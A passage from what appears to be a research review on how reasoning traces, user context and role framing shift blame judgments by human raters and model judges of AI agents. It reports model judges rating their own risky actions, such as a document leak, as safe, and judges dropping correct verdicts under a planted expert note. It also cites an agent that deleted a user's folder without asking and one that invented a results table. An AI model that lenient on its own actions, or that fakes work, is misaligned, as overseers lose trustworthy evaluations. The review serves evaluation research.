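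Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, adding words such as "might" to some versions and "definitely" to others. Participants flagged errors in 50.4% of hedged examples, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust barely changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70, in the same order). The flagging rates are too low to be averages over the flawed examples alone, so they evidently include cases where participants flagged sound reasoning. The rate may therefore have dropped partly because participants were generally reluctant to challenge confident prose, which would lead to fewer false flags as well as more missed errors.

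Every participant in that experiment saw reasoning, so it can't show whether hiding the reasoning would have been better. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) comes a little closer to answering this, because one of the six formats it compared was a direct answer with no reasoning shown. Its 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, judged GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or factual question-answering. The original solutions all reached the correct answer, and the researchers inserted a single error into some of them.

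| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Inserted errors located | Reliance (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.0% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22.0% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Several attempts, with the majority answer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26.0% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
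| A series of smaller subproblems | 22.0% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| A reusable template applied to the problem | 14.0% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for checking. Participants located fewer errors with it than with the direct answer, and raised more than twice as many false alarms as with plain steps. The subproblem format produced the most false alarms, but participants located 90.5% of the inserted errors with it, so a format people like isn't necessarily bad for checking. It also got the most votes, 13 out of 50, for making errors easiest to locate. Plain steps got 10 votes but did slightly better in practice.

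These percentages come from few judgments. Each participant judged each format once on the error task, so the false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two people and five people. The location rates also aren't fully comparable, because for the factual questions Lim and colleagues inserted errors only into the subproblem and template formats. The results are strong enough to show that a project shouldn't choose a display by asking raters which one they like, but not to rank the six formats.

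Both experiments measured error detection and trust, not blame, and their problems didn't include a user who might share the fault. A rater who finds the error in the folder agent's reasoning could still decide that the user's instructions caused it.

### A first verdict before the trace

Asking raters for a verdict before showing them the trace seems like a natural safeguard, since they commit themselves before the model's account can influence them. The annotators in *PrivacyAlign* similarly saw an AI-written comparison only after they had chosen. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how much reasoning persuades people who have already decided.

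The 752 participants played hiring managers and earned money for correct decisions. For each candidate, they decided whether to hire, saw an AI system's recommendation, then decided again. One group saw the recommendation alone, a second saw it with brief reasoning, and a third saw it with extensive reasoning. In the second half, participants also saw a score for the candidate's personality fit, which counted most toward the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

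Even so, participants who saw reasoning deferred to the AI more. In this half, final decisions matched the recommendation 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Participants who saw reasoning also made poorer use of the personality score, which the AI did not have. Access to the score improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, but by 16.2 and 15.0 points in the groups with reasoning.

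People who have already reached a verdict can clearly still be swayed. But every group decided first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so weakened the effect. The extensive version's added length made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that the amount of text about one party moves a judgment by itself. However, agreeing with a recommendation differs from blaming someone, and even the brief version contained a complete argument.

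Because raters record a first verdict before seeing the model's reasoning, the project can measure how far each rater's verdict moves afterward. That change alone doesn't show whether the rater responded to relevant facts or to fluent prose.

All these experiments used reasoning that had been made easy to read. Chen and colleagues showed a streamlined version of the model's raw reasoning, and Park and colleagues prompted a model to write coherent explanations. An agent's unedited reasoning, with its repetitions and abandoned ideas, may persuade people less or may just be harder to check.

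### From visible reasoning to blame

If traces affect blame beyond the facts they supply, one likely reason is that they make the model seem more like it has a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies on the second part of this explanation, whether perceiving a mind in an AI affects blame.

In the first study, 180 people read about wrongs based on real incidents, such as a photo service labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mental capacities, such as planning, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. The AI received only about 8% on average. Each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. This was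 a correlation, and it may partly reflect people who were inclined to blame the AI persuading themselves that it had a mind.

The second study therefore varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI with a name, an age, a height and hobbies, and others read about the same AI without these details. The details raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.36 to 3.03 out of seven. They did not reduce the fault assigned to anyone else, and ratings for the programmer and the company were slightly but not significantly higher.

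In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time over an AI that had shown violent videos to a small child. When the description gave the AI a mind, its share rose from 5.82% to 10.20% and the company's share fell from 29.46% to 23.20%. Joo used one-tailed tests, with p-values of .04 and .045, and neither difference would have passed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. The description also said that the AI "can make intentional decisions", which is close to telling participants that it acted intentionally, and blame depends partly on intent.

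There is therefore reasonable evidence that people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind, but the effect is modest. Whether they also blame other people less seems to depend on the response format, since blame moved away from the company only when the shares had to add up to 100%. None of the studies let participants blame the AI's user, so they can't show whether a researcher who had asked for a tidy folder would be blamed less if the AI seemed to have a mind.

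The first step, that seeing a trace leads people to perceive a mind in the model, is still a hypothesis. Lack and colleagues argue that readers associate phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" with human thought. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) proposes testing a related prediction, that people will find an assistant more intelligent when they see an explanation of its output. In experiments with 2,702 people, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) found that describing an AI as autonomous or sentient increased how much mind people perceived in it. But a trace rarely describes the model in those terms, so readers have to infer any mind from how the trace is written.

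*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. Its 234 participants told a chatbot about a habit or a troubling feeling. Before its advice appeared, some saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds that expressed either emotional support or expertise, and the rest saw none. Supportive thinking raised the chatbot's perceived empathy from 45.81 to 55.61 out of 100 and its warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of seven. Expert thinking raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.72 to 71.62. Neither kind raised perceived competence. Some who saw supportive thinking called the chatbot "real" or "human".

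These results only partly support the hypothesis. The panels stated the chatbot's values and contained no actual reasoning. When Cox and colleagues asked participants after the conversations how far they believed that chatbots have feelings and intelligence, the answers did not differ between the groups. The experiment also raises the possibility that raters would forgive a model more readily if visible thinking made it seem warmer and better intentioned. That would counteract any extra blame from seeing the model as a mind.

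### What a shift does to training labels

Suppose that showing traces does change how raters judge a response. The damage to training depends on whether the change falls equally on the two responses being compared. A standard way to model the comparison gives each response a merit, r, and turns the gap in merit into a probability. Adding a term b for the shift that the display causes in each response gives:

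P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B + b_A − b_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps a gap of zero to 50% and larger gaps to probabilities nearer 0 or 100%. Only the difference between the two shifts matters. If traces lower both responses by the same amount, whether 0.5 or 5, the shifts cancel and the label doesn't change.

Suppose, for illustration, that response A asks about "old exports", response B deletes it, and the true gap is 0.4 in favour of asking. With no shift, or with equal shifts, 60% of raters prefer asking. If B's trace contains the damning remark about the risk, which lowers B's score by 0.5, and A's trace has no effect, the gap grows to 0.9 and 71% prefer asking. If B's trace instead sounds assured and raises B's score by 0.5, the gap becomes −0.1 and only 48% prefer asking, so the majority favours the deletion.

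For a rough sense of scale, the move from 77.3% to about 81.5% agreement in Chen and colleagues' experiment is a shift of about 0.25 in these units. A shift of that size against the asking response would cut its support from 60% to 54%, leaving it still preferred. A shift reverses a preference only when it is larger than the true gap, so close comparisons are the most easily reversed.

Equal shifts are most likely when both responses come from the same model and their traces are similar in length and tone. They are unlikely when only one response comes with a trace, or when one trace is hedged and the other confident. The cancellation also assumes that the display adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If reading traces made raters twice as sensitive to differences in merit, the gap of 0.4 would act like a gap of 0.8. The responses would keep their order, but the share of raters who prefer asking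 would rise to 69%.

A reward model trained on the 71% labels will infer a gap of 0.9, and collecting more labels will only make that estimate more precise. Hiding the traces from the reward model doesn't solve this. If deletions tend to come with confident traces, the reward model will learn to score deletions higher because raters approved of the confidence. Shifts in the ratings will mostly average out as noise only if they are unrelated to the content of the responses.

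When raters score one response at a time, no second response cancels the shift. Suppose 60% of raters would call a deletion acceptable, and showing the trace lowers their judgment by 0.5 on the same scale. The share falls to 48%, which changes the majority verdict from acceptable to unacceptable. If every response shifts by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but fewer of them pass. A developer who compared this pass rate with one from an earlier project that hid the traces could wrongly conclude that the model had become worse, when the only change was that raters could see the traces.

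For pairwise training labels, it is safer to have raters judge without traces first and train on that verdict, then show them the traces and keep their second verdict for diagnosis. The drawback is that two identical deletions receive the same training label even if one agent wrote down the risk and the other did not recognize it. Where that distinction matters, someone has to read the trace, preferably a reviewer who can also see the rest of the record and whose verdict doesn't feed into the reward.

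## Deciding whether raters see the user's circumstances

The agent's reasoning trace doesn't include much of the folder case, such as the user's earlier messages, her settings and her deadline. A rating project has to decide how much of this its raters should read. This differs from deciding whether to show them the trace, because the agent knew some of these facts and may have had no way of knowing others.

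### What raters usually lack

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) divide the context missing from a request into the request's scope, such as its purpose or the level of detail wanted, and attributes of the user, such as expertise, age or location. They had three language models classify 3,580 requests from five datasets that developers use to compare models, and all three classified 1,881 of the requests as needing more context. With an agent, user context also includes earlier instructions, permissions and settings.

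Some of a user's circumstances never enter the log, because the user leaves them out to save time or doesn't know that they matter. What users do disclose may include illness or debt, which a company has good reason to keep from raters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, using a language model to find and label 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something. The agent had failed to follow a clear instruction in 36% of episodes, and the instruction had been vague in 15%. In 27%, the cause was unclear from the log. Two human experts who labelled 100 episodes agreed less often about the cause (65%) than about anything else they coded. An early check also found that the model had blamed agents by citing project files and actions that weren't in the log, so the researchers added a second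 pass to remove unsupported claims. These figures don't measure how often users are at fault, since they cover only episodes in which the user complained.

In the folder case, a rater who reads only the one-line request lacks context that could count against either party. If the user wrote that morning that she needed the interviews in "old exports" for her report, the agent ignored a need it knew about. If the program warned her, when she switched off delete protection, that deletions would be permanent, she ignored a warning.

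### Agreement and rankings

Malaviya and colleagues had no real context for their requests, so they used language models to invent it as follow-up questions and answers. A question about whether coffee is healthy might come with the information that the user has high blood pressure. People and model judges (language models that grade other models' output) then compared pairs of responses. In one condition, neither the responding models nor the evaluators were given the context. In another, only the evaluators were given it, and in the last, both were.

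Context raised agreement between evaluators by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. All of the increases among model judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six among people was. Raters could also agree more without being more accurate, because those who all read the same striking fact may all lean the same way. People who had the context also had to check each response against it, item by item, before choosing, which may account for part of their gain in agreement.

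The study is better known for its reversed rankings. The table gives the first model's lead over the second in percentage points, so a change of sign means the ranking reversed.

| Models compared | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for evaluators and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −8.5 | −9.7 | +19.8 |
| | Model judges | −13.9 | +7.7 | +36.3 |
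| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21.3 | +9.4 | +31.1 |
| | Model judges | +0.3 | −9.7 | +50.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15.3 | −13.3 | +15.0 |
| | Model judges | +16.0 | −6.3 | +28.0 |

When only the evaluators had the context, model judges reversed all three rankings and people reversed none. People reversed two rankings when the responding models also had the context, but they were then judging different responses. The study is therefore weak evidence that showing human raters the context changes which of two fixed responses they prefer. But people judged only 100 requests per pair of models, so the study could easily have missed a modest shift.

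### The same advice for a different user

Later work has moved from preference to harm, where a user's circumstances matter more. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and finance questions that anyone might ask. OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, inventing clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and filling in 14 details for each, including income and debt.

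Without a user profile, o3 scored answers at about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it scored the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health answers and stayed level on financial ones. For users of low vulnerability, scores stayed level or rose slightly. Nobody checked o3's scores against expert judgments, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

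The answering models had not seen any of these profiles. A score of 3 therefore means that the advice would be risky for that person, not that the model was at fault. At most, the model should have asked a question or added a warning.

To test whether real users might have disclosed the important details themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details to each question. They chose the details either by how relevant professionals considered them or by how likely users said they were to mention them. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five details for health and 3.75 for finance. With more disclosure, scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores given without a profile. The remaining danger may have come from the nine or more details left out of the question, which the model could not have known, or from the model's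 failure to act on important details it did have. A rater would need to know which in order to assign fault, but the scores don't distinguish the two explanations.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, come closer to measuring what a model could have known. They collected ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and built each user's health profile only from what that user had revealed in earlier conversations. A model judge scored 5,657 conversations with and without the profile. Adding the profile raised the share rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points across the four countries; in India it rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while 6% to 10% of those first rated high-risk became low-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since exercise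 that suits most people can injure someone with a history of surgery.

Even these profiles may overstate how much information the model had. A fact from an old conversation is available to the model only if the product's memory brings it into the current one.

### People who took part and people who only read

A rater knows less than the user and also judges the user's actions as an observer. Psychologists have proposed an actor-observer asymmetry, in which people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar asymmetry affects responsibility shared with an AI system in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. Their 601 participants read about a two-member bank team that had discriminated against loan applicants, then divided 100 points of responsibility between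 the members. Some read that "you" were on the team, and others read that "Jo" was.

Participants gave themselves 55.6 points and Jo 64.1 when the other member was an AI system, and 45.3 and 55.1 when it was a human colleague. The events were the same, so the gap between their scores for themselves and for Jo is a view effect produced by the reader's role. It was about as large with a human colleague as with an AI system, which suggests it has little to do with AI. A user who reports an incident and a rater who reads the report could therefore divide the fault differently even if both know the same facts. But these participants only imagined taking part, and the human in the story worked alongside the AI system instead of giving it instructions.

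In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), outsiders who viewed scenes of AI misbehaviour found fault with the human in every scenario, sometimes for unclear prompting and sometimes for not switching to another system. The study had no comparison group in the user's position, so it doesn't show that outsiders blame users more than users blame themselves.

Studies of real conversations have compared participants with outsiders on other judgments, with mixed results. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, participants gave their own recorded exchanges about the same usability ratings as replacement raters gave exchanges they had not taken part in. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, found no clear relation between users' and outsiders' ratings of how closely a chatbot's style matched the user's, and the outsiders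 agreed little with one another. *Substance over Style* (2025) reports that experts reading coaching conversations agreed with users more than an automatic rater did. Outsiders can evidently stand in for participants on some judgments, but Nyilasy and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume they can do so for responsibility.

Asking raters how satisfied they are doesn't avoid the problem either. In *GAUGE* (2026), a human panel rated transcripts of agents carrying out tasks for users. The agent had failed at the task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Only judges that knew the policy the agent had to follow did better. The panel lacked the agent's rules, which raters need as much as the user's circumstances.

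### Whether the change is a bias at all

The results about user profiles could all be correct without any of them showing bias. Fasting is dangerous for someone with an ulcer, so a judge who learns about the ulcer ought to lower the score. Kempermann and colleagues' results for low-vulnerability profiles support this view. These profiles had the same 14 fields as the others, but o3 did not lower its scores when it saw them, so it was not simply harsher whenever it read more about a user.

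The objection mostly succeeds for safety ratings but is weaker for fault, which depends on what each party knew and could have done. In the folder case, the deadline makes the loss of the transcripts worse, but if nobody mentioned it to the agent, it isn't evidence of how carefully the agent behaved. A rater who blames the agent more because of the deadline is mistaking the severity of the harm for evidence of fault.

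Judges can also give relevant context too much weight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%. Model judges that saw the same facts chose personalised answers substantially more often, and matched users' clear preferences only about 60% of the time. When ten of the users repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 68%. This inconsistency could explain some of the disagreement between users and model judges, but probably not the models' lean towards personalised answers. It is unknown whether human raters show the same lean when they assign fault.

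One way to separate information from emphasis is to add irrelevant context of equal length. In a version of this test, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 model judges classify requests containing recent slang or references to recent events. The requests came with no explanation, the right explanation, or one from another request. The right explanation raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. The wrong one made no notable difference. That is reassuring, but a slang definition, unlike a user's circumstances, gives a judge nobody to sympathise with or blame.

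A closer control for the folder case would be a passage about the user's recent house move. Suppose raters assign the agent 60% of the fault when they read only the request, 48% when they also read the user's earlier messages, and 57% when an equally long passage about the move replaces those messages. If the effects add, 3 points of the 12-point drop come from having more text about her and 9 from the content of the messages. Based on the camera experiments, we would expect the extra text to shift blame towards the user by making her more prominent, while sympathy for her would shift it towards the agent. Raters might also assume the move matters because somebody chose to include it, so the instructions should include a warning that records contain routine details.

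The other control moves the same messages from the top of the page to the bottom, so any difference in ratings would be a view effect. This tests only order, so finding no difference would not show that length is harmless.

### Which circumstances to show

When raters judge fault, a workable rule is to show them a fact if it bears on what a party should have done and that party knew it or could reasonably have found it out before acting. For an agent, the facts it could have found out include any it could have learned by opening a file, reading a setting or asking. The same test applies to the user, who knew things the agent did not. Raters should therefore see who could have known each fact, and should judge the two parties separately.

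| Fact in the folder case | Who could have known it | What raters should see |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the agent to stop asking about small things | Both | Her exact words, since they cover only "small things" |
| She had switched off delete protection | The user; the agent if it could read the setting | The fact, and whether the agent could read the setting |
| She had no backup | The user; the agent if it could check or ask | The fact, and whether the agent checked |
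| Her report was due in the morning | The user; the agent only if she had mentioned it | The fact if she had mentioned it; otherwise nothing until after the verdict on the agent |
| The names of the people she interviewed | The user; the agent if it opened the files | Nothing, because the names don't affect fault |

The last row is easy because the names are irrelevant, but privacy is harder to protect when a sensitive fact matters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that safeguards based on user profiles require companies to read and keep more personal information, and suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. A rating project can go further by showing only the relevant message with identifying details removed. A summary reveals less than the message, but its writer decides how the user comes across, so the exact words are better when the user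 has agreed to share them.

When the decisive fact is missing or too private to show, the form should let raters answer that they cannot tell, as Tang and colleagues' form did. Otherwise raters have to guess, and they will probably base their guess on whichever party they have read more about.

If the verdicts will be used to train a model, the reward model also needs the context the raters saw. Suppose raters approve of a deletion when the user had said the folder was disposable, and reject the same deletion when she had said she needed it. A reward model given only the one-line request and the deletion receives contradictory labels for identical inputs. It can learn only their average, which depends on how many users of each kind were in the sample.

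## When the judge is a model

Agents produce more and longer records than people can grade by hand, so developers give much of the grading to model judges. A model judge sees both the agent and the user as text, so neither is visually more prominent. But the structure of the text can have some of the same effect on blame as a camera angle.

A chat model reads one continuous sequence, which markers divide into turns. A system prompt at the top contains standing instructions, such as the role the model should take. User turns contain what somebody sends to the model, and assistant turns contain what the model has written. Whoever sets up the judge decides where the record goes in this sequence. In the folder case, a developer could paste the log into a user turn of a new conversation and ask for a verdict. She could also continue the original conversation and ask the agent, right after the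 deletion, how risky it was. The delete command would then be in the judge's own turn. A system prompt could also tell the judge that it was the agent, or that it is an outside auditor, and any item in the record could appear early or late.

None of these choices alters what happened to the folder. If one of them changes the verdict, that is a view effect.

### The judge's own turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models rate an action differently when it appears in their own turn rather than a user's. Ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions such as code patches and forwarded emails. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user turn of a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own turn, either earlier in the conversation or in the same response as the rating. Models often rated the same action as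 safer or more correct when it was in their own turn.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Presenting work as the judge's own also made judges worse at telling good work from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own patches for software problems, it scored a patch that passed the tests above one that failed about 99% of the time in the baseline, 92% when the patch appeared in one of its earlier turns, and 89% when the patch and the rating were in the same response.

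Telling the judge who had written the code made little difference. Average scores on the ten-point scale usually differed by no more than half a point between baseline prompts that named the judge as the author and those that named another model. The effect was strongest when the judge had actually produced the action, and it often disappeared when the researchers put another model's action in the judge's turn.

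Placing an action in the judge's own turn is therefore an imperfect parallel to changing the camera angle on a taped confession, because the angle influenced viewers who had taken no part in the interrogation. Khullar and colleagues also asked about risk and correctness, in cases with no user who might share the blame. Their results still suggest that an agent would rate its own deletion as less serious when reviewing it in the same conversation than in a new one.

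### Who tells the story

A record's wording can also convey a viewpoint. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models judged who was at fault in disputes narrated by one of the parties. Retelling a dispute from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Small surface edits changed 7.5%, which is within the 4% to 13% range for how often the models disagreed with themselves even without edits.

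The least clear-cut verdicts changed most often. Across all the kinds of edit, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. One edit replaced the narrator's closing question about whether they had behaved badly with a statement that they had done nothing wrong. After that edit, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. A user who insists in an incident report that she did nothing wrong might make a model judge more likely to blame her.

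In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and LLaMA-4-Maverick scored moral dilemmas differently when the prompt asked them to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent. Changing the order of the actions also affected LLaMA-4-Maverick's scores, but affected GPT-4o's less.

### Actors and observers among people

In 1972, long before models acted as judges, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed the actor-observer asymmetry. The theory holds that actors explain their actions by the situation, while observers explain them by the actor's lasting traits. It covered actions of every kind, not only failures. Textbooks came to treat it as settled, and Storms's reversed-videotape experiment became one of the standard citations for it.

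The evidence is much weaker than that reputation. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) summarises Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies. The average difference between actors and observers was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model and type of score. Correcting for possible publication bias brought it to zero. For comparison, the gap in judged intent between body camera and dashboard camera footage in Turner and colleagues' first experiment was 0.43.

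The predicted pattern did appear for negative events, but the opposite pattern appeared for positive ones, so the two cancelled out. The predicted pattern also appeared when the event was hypothetical or when the experimenters portrayed the actor as highly unusual. Twenty studies analysed explanations in people's own words instead of using rating scales, and their average was 0.32. The average was 0.42 in the ten of these that covered only people who were close to each other.

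The exception for negative events matters most here, because people rarely ask who was at fault unless something has gone wrong. It also helps explain Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people took less responsibility for a discriminatory loan decision than they gave to Jo. That event was both negative and hypothetical, so the result fits Malle's exceptions but does not support the general rule.

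Malle and colleagues then ran six studies and again found no evidence for the classic asymmetry. Actors and observers did differ in other ways, including whether they explained an action by the person's reasons or by the background to those reasons. In the folder case, "it took 'old' to mean unused" would give the agent's reason, while "its developers trained it to finish quickly" would give background. A form with only two boxes, one for the agent and one for the circumstances, would not record that difference.

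### One failure, two roles

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the asymmetry in model judges. The paper calls it a well-established concept, which overstates the evidence from studies of people. However, all the paper's records describe failures, where the evidence for the asymmetry is strongest.

The experiment used 200 short records across ten fields, such as coding, translation and customer service. GPT-5.1 wrote them, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure open to argument. Half show a person and an agent, and the rest show two agents, one planning the work and the other carrying it out. In an example close to the folder case, one agent asks another to clean up the code in a file. The second agent removes 12 lines of unused imports and functions, assuming this is what "clean up" means. The request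 was vague, but the agent also failed to ask a simple question.

Each model judged each record twice. One system prompt told it that it had performed the actions, and the other that it was reviewing another agent's actions. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (a fault in the agent that acted) and an external one (such as a vague request). The flip rate is the share of records on which the two verdicts differed. Each set has 100 records, so the figures below are both counts and percentages.

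| Records | Model | Agent blamed in both roles | Agent blamed in neither role | Agent blamed only in the observer role (expected) | Agent blamed only in the actor role (reversed) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and agent | GPT-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| | GPT-5 | 72 | 5 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 79 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 51 | 16 | 29 | 4 | 33 |
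| | QwQ-32B | 74 | 5 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Two agents | GPT-5.1 | 42 | 32 | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| | GPT-5 | 33 | 34 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 32 | 40 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 30 | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 32 | 36 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| | QwQ-32B | 28 | 43 | 25 | 4 | 29 |

On the records with a person, GPT-5 blamed the agent for 73 failures when it played the agent and for 94 when it played the reviewer. Between the first role and the second, 22 verdicts changed to blaming the agent and 1 changed the other way. Li and colleagues asked only once per role, so some of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency. But if the role had no effect, about as many verdicts should change in each direction, and 22 to 1 is far from even, even before any formal significance test.

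GPT-5.1 flipped its verdict on only 6 of the 100 failures, 5 in the expected direction and 1 in reverse. Li and colleagues conclude that greater capability reduces the asymmetry without removing it. But GPT-5.1 may have flipped so rarely because it blamed the agent in both roles for the other 94 failures, which left few verdicts for the role to change. On the records with two agents, it showed no such tendency, and its flips were 23 expected and 3 reversed, similar to those of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model.

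The 94 is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that models tend to side with the human user, and they may be right. But GPT-5.1's instructions for these records asked for a user who leaves out something that "seems obvious to a human" and an agent that confidently gets it wrong. It is reasonable to blame an agent for missing something obvious. GPT-5.1 was also judging stories it had written. Comparing the two sets doesn't resolve this, because they contain different failures as well as different kinds of requester.

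Li and colleagues' results are also in tension with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found that merely telling a model it was the author hardly changed its scores. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment had not produced the actions they were told were theirs, yet their verdicts shifted. One possible reason is that the prompts assigned a job as well as authorship. For the records with a person, the template asked for a helpful-assistant prompt in one role and a quality-reviewer prompt in the other, and a quality reviewer's job is to find faults. Another possible reason is that the records were close calls, so a small influence was enough to change the verdict.

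### What cases without a right answer can show

A benchmark without right answers can show that a judge is inconsistent. If GPT-5 blames the agent in one role and the request in the other, either at least one verdict is wrong or the case was too close for a two-way choice. The benchmark can't show which role gives more accurate verdicts, or whether a consistent judge is a good one. GPT-5.1's 94 matching verdicts could reflect sound judgment or a fixed prejudice against agents.

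The flip rates also don't measure how often roles would matter in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 wrote every record to be arguable, and because the choice is forced, a drop in the judge's confidence in the agent's guilt from 52% to 48% would count as a full flip. The same change of role might have no effect when the log plainly shows the cause.

Before training a model to resist the effect, Li and colleagues built two further tests in which the cause of each failure is known. An agent answered questions about financial reports or databases using material that another component had retrieved. A failure's cause was external if the necessary material was missing, and internal if the material was there but the answer was wrong. QwQ-32B's diagnosis changed with its role in 18.1% of the financial cases and 26.9% of the database cases, and was correct in only 54.9% and 34.8%, respectively. So role can affect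 the diagnosis even when there is a right answer. However, the prompts cast the model as a defensive executor or a critical reviewer, so it may have sounded defensive because it was following instructions.

### A misleading note

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of pressure on model judges, which is other people's opinions of the case. The judges had to decide whether an agent had completed its task, and they could check the facts themselves by reading the agent's full record, running code, querying databases or searching the web. Each case had a right answer against which the verdict could be checked.

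Each judge first assessed a run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. The researchers then added a note to the system prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and the judge assessed the run three more times. The main measure was how many of the judge's correct verdicts the note overturned.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if the note opposes only correct verdicts | Accuracy if the note opposes every verdict |
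|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues report that judges abandoned up to 40% of their correct verdicts, which is roughly the rate for the most affected judge, Opus 4.7, across all five sets of tasks. The highest rate on a single set was 77%, when Qwen3-235B abandoned 36 of 47 correct verdicts on one group of database tasks. Sonnet 4.6 looks the most resistant, but in two of the five sets it was judging its own work. On the other three, the note led it to abandon 21% of its correct verdicts.

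To find out how the judges went wrong, three other model runs compared each judge's work with and without the note and voted on a cause:

- In over-trust, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then gave way. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in a database, wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run.
- In hallucination, the judge made up a reason. One found nine files correctly sorted by size, then decided that the agent must have sorted them in the wrong directory, although its own check showed the directory was right.
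- In under-investigation, the judge stopped too early. An agent had invented a 12-row table instead of analysing a database of about 300,000 employees. Without the note, the judge discovered this after querying the real tables. With a note saying that the work was complete, it never queried them.

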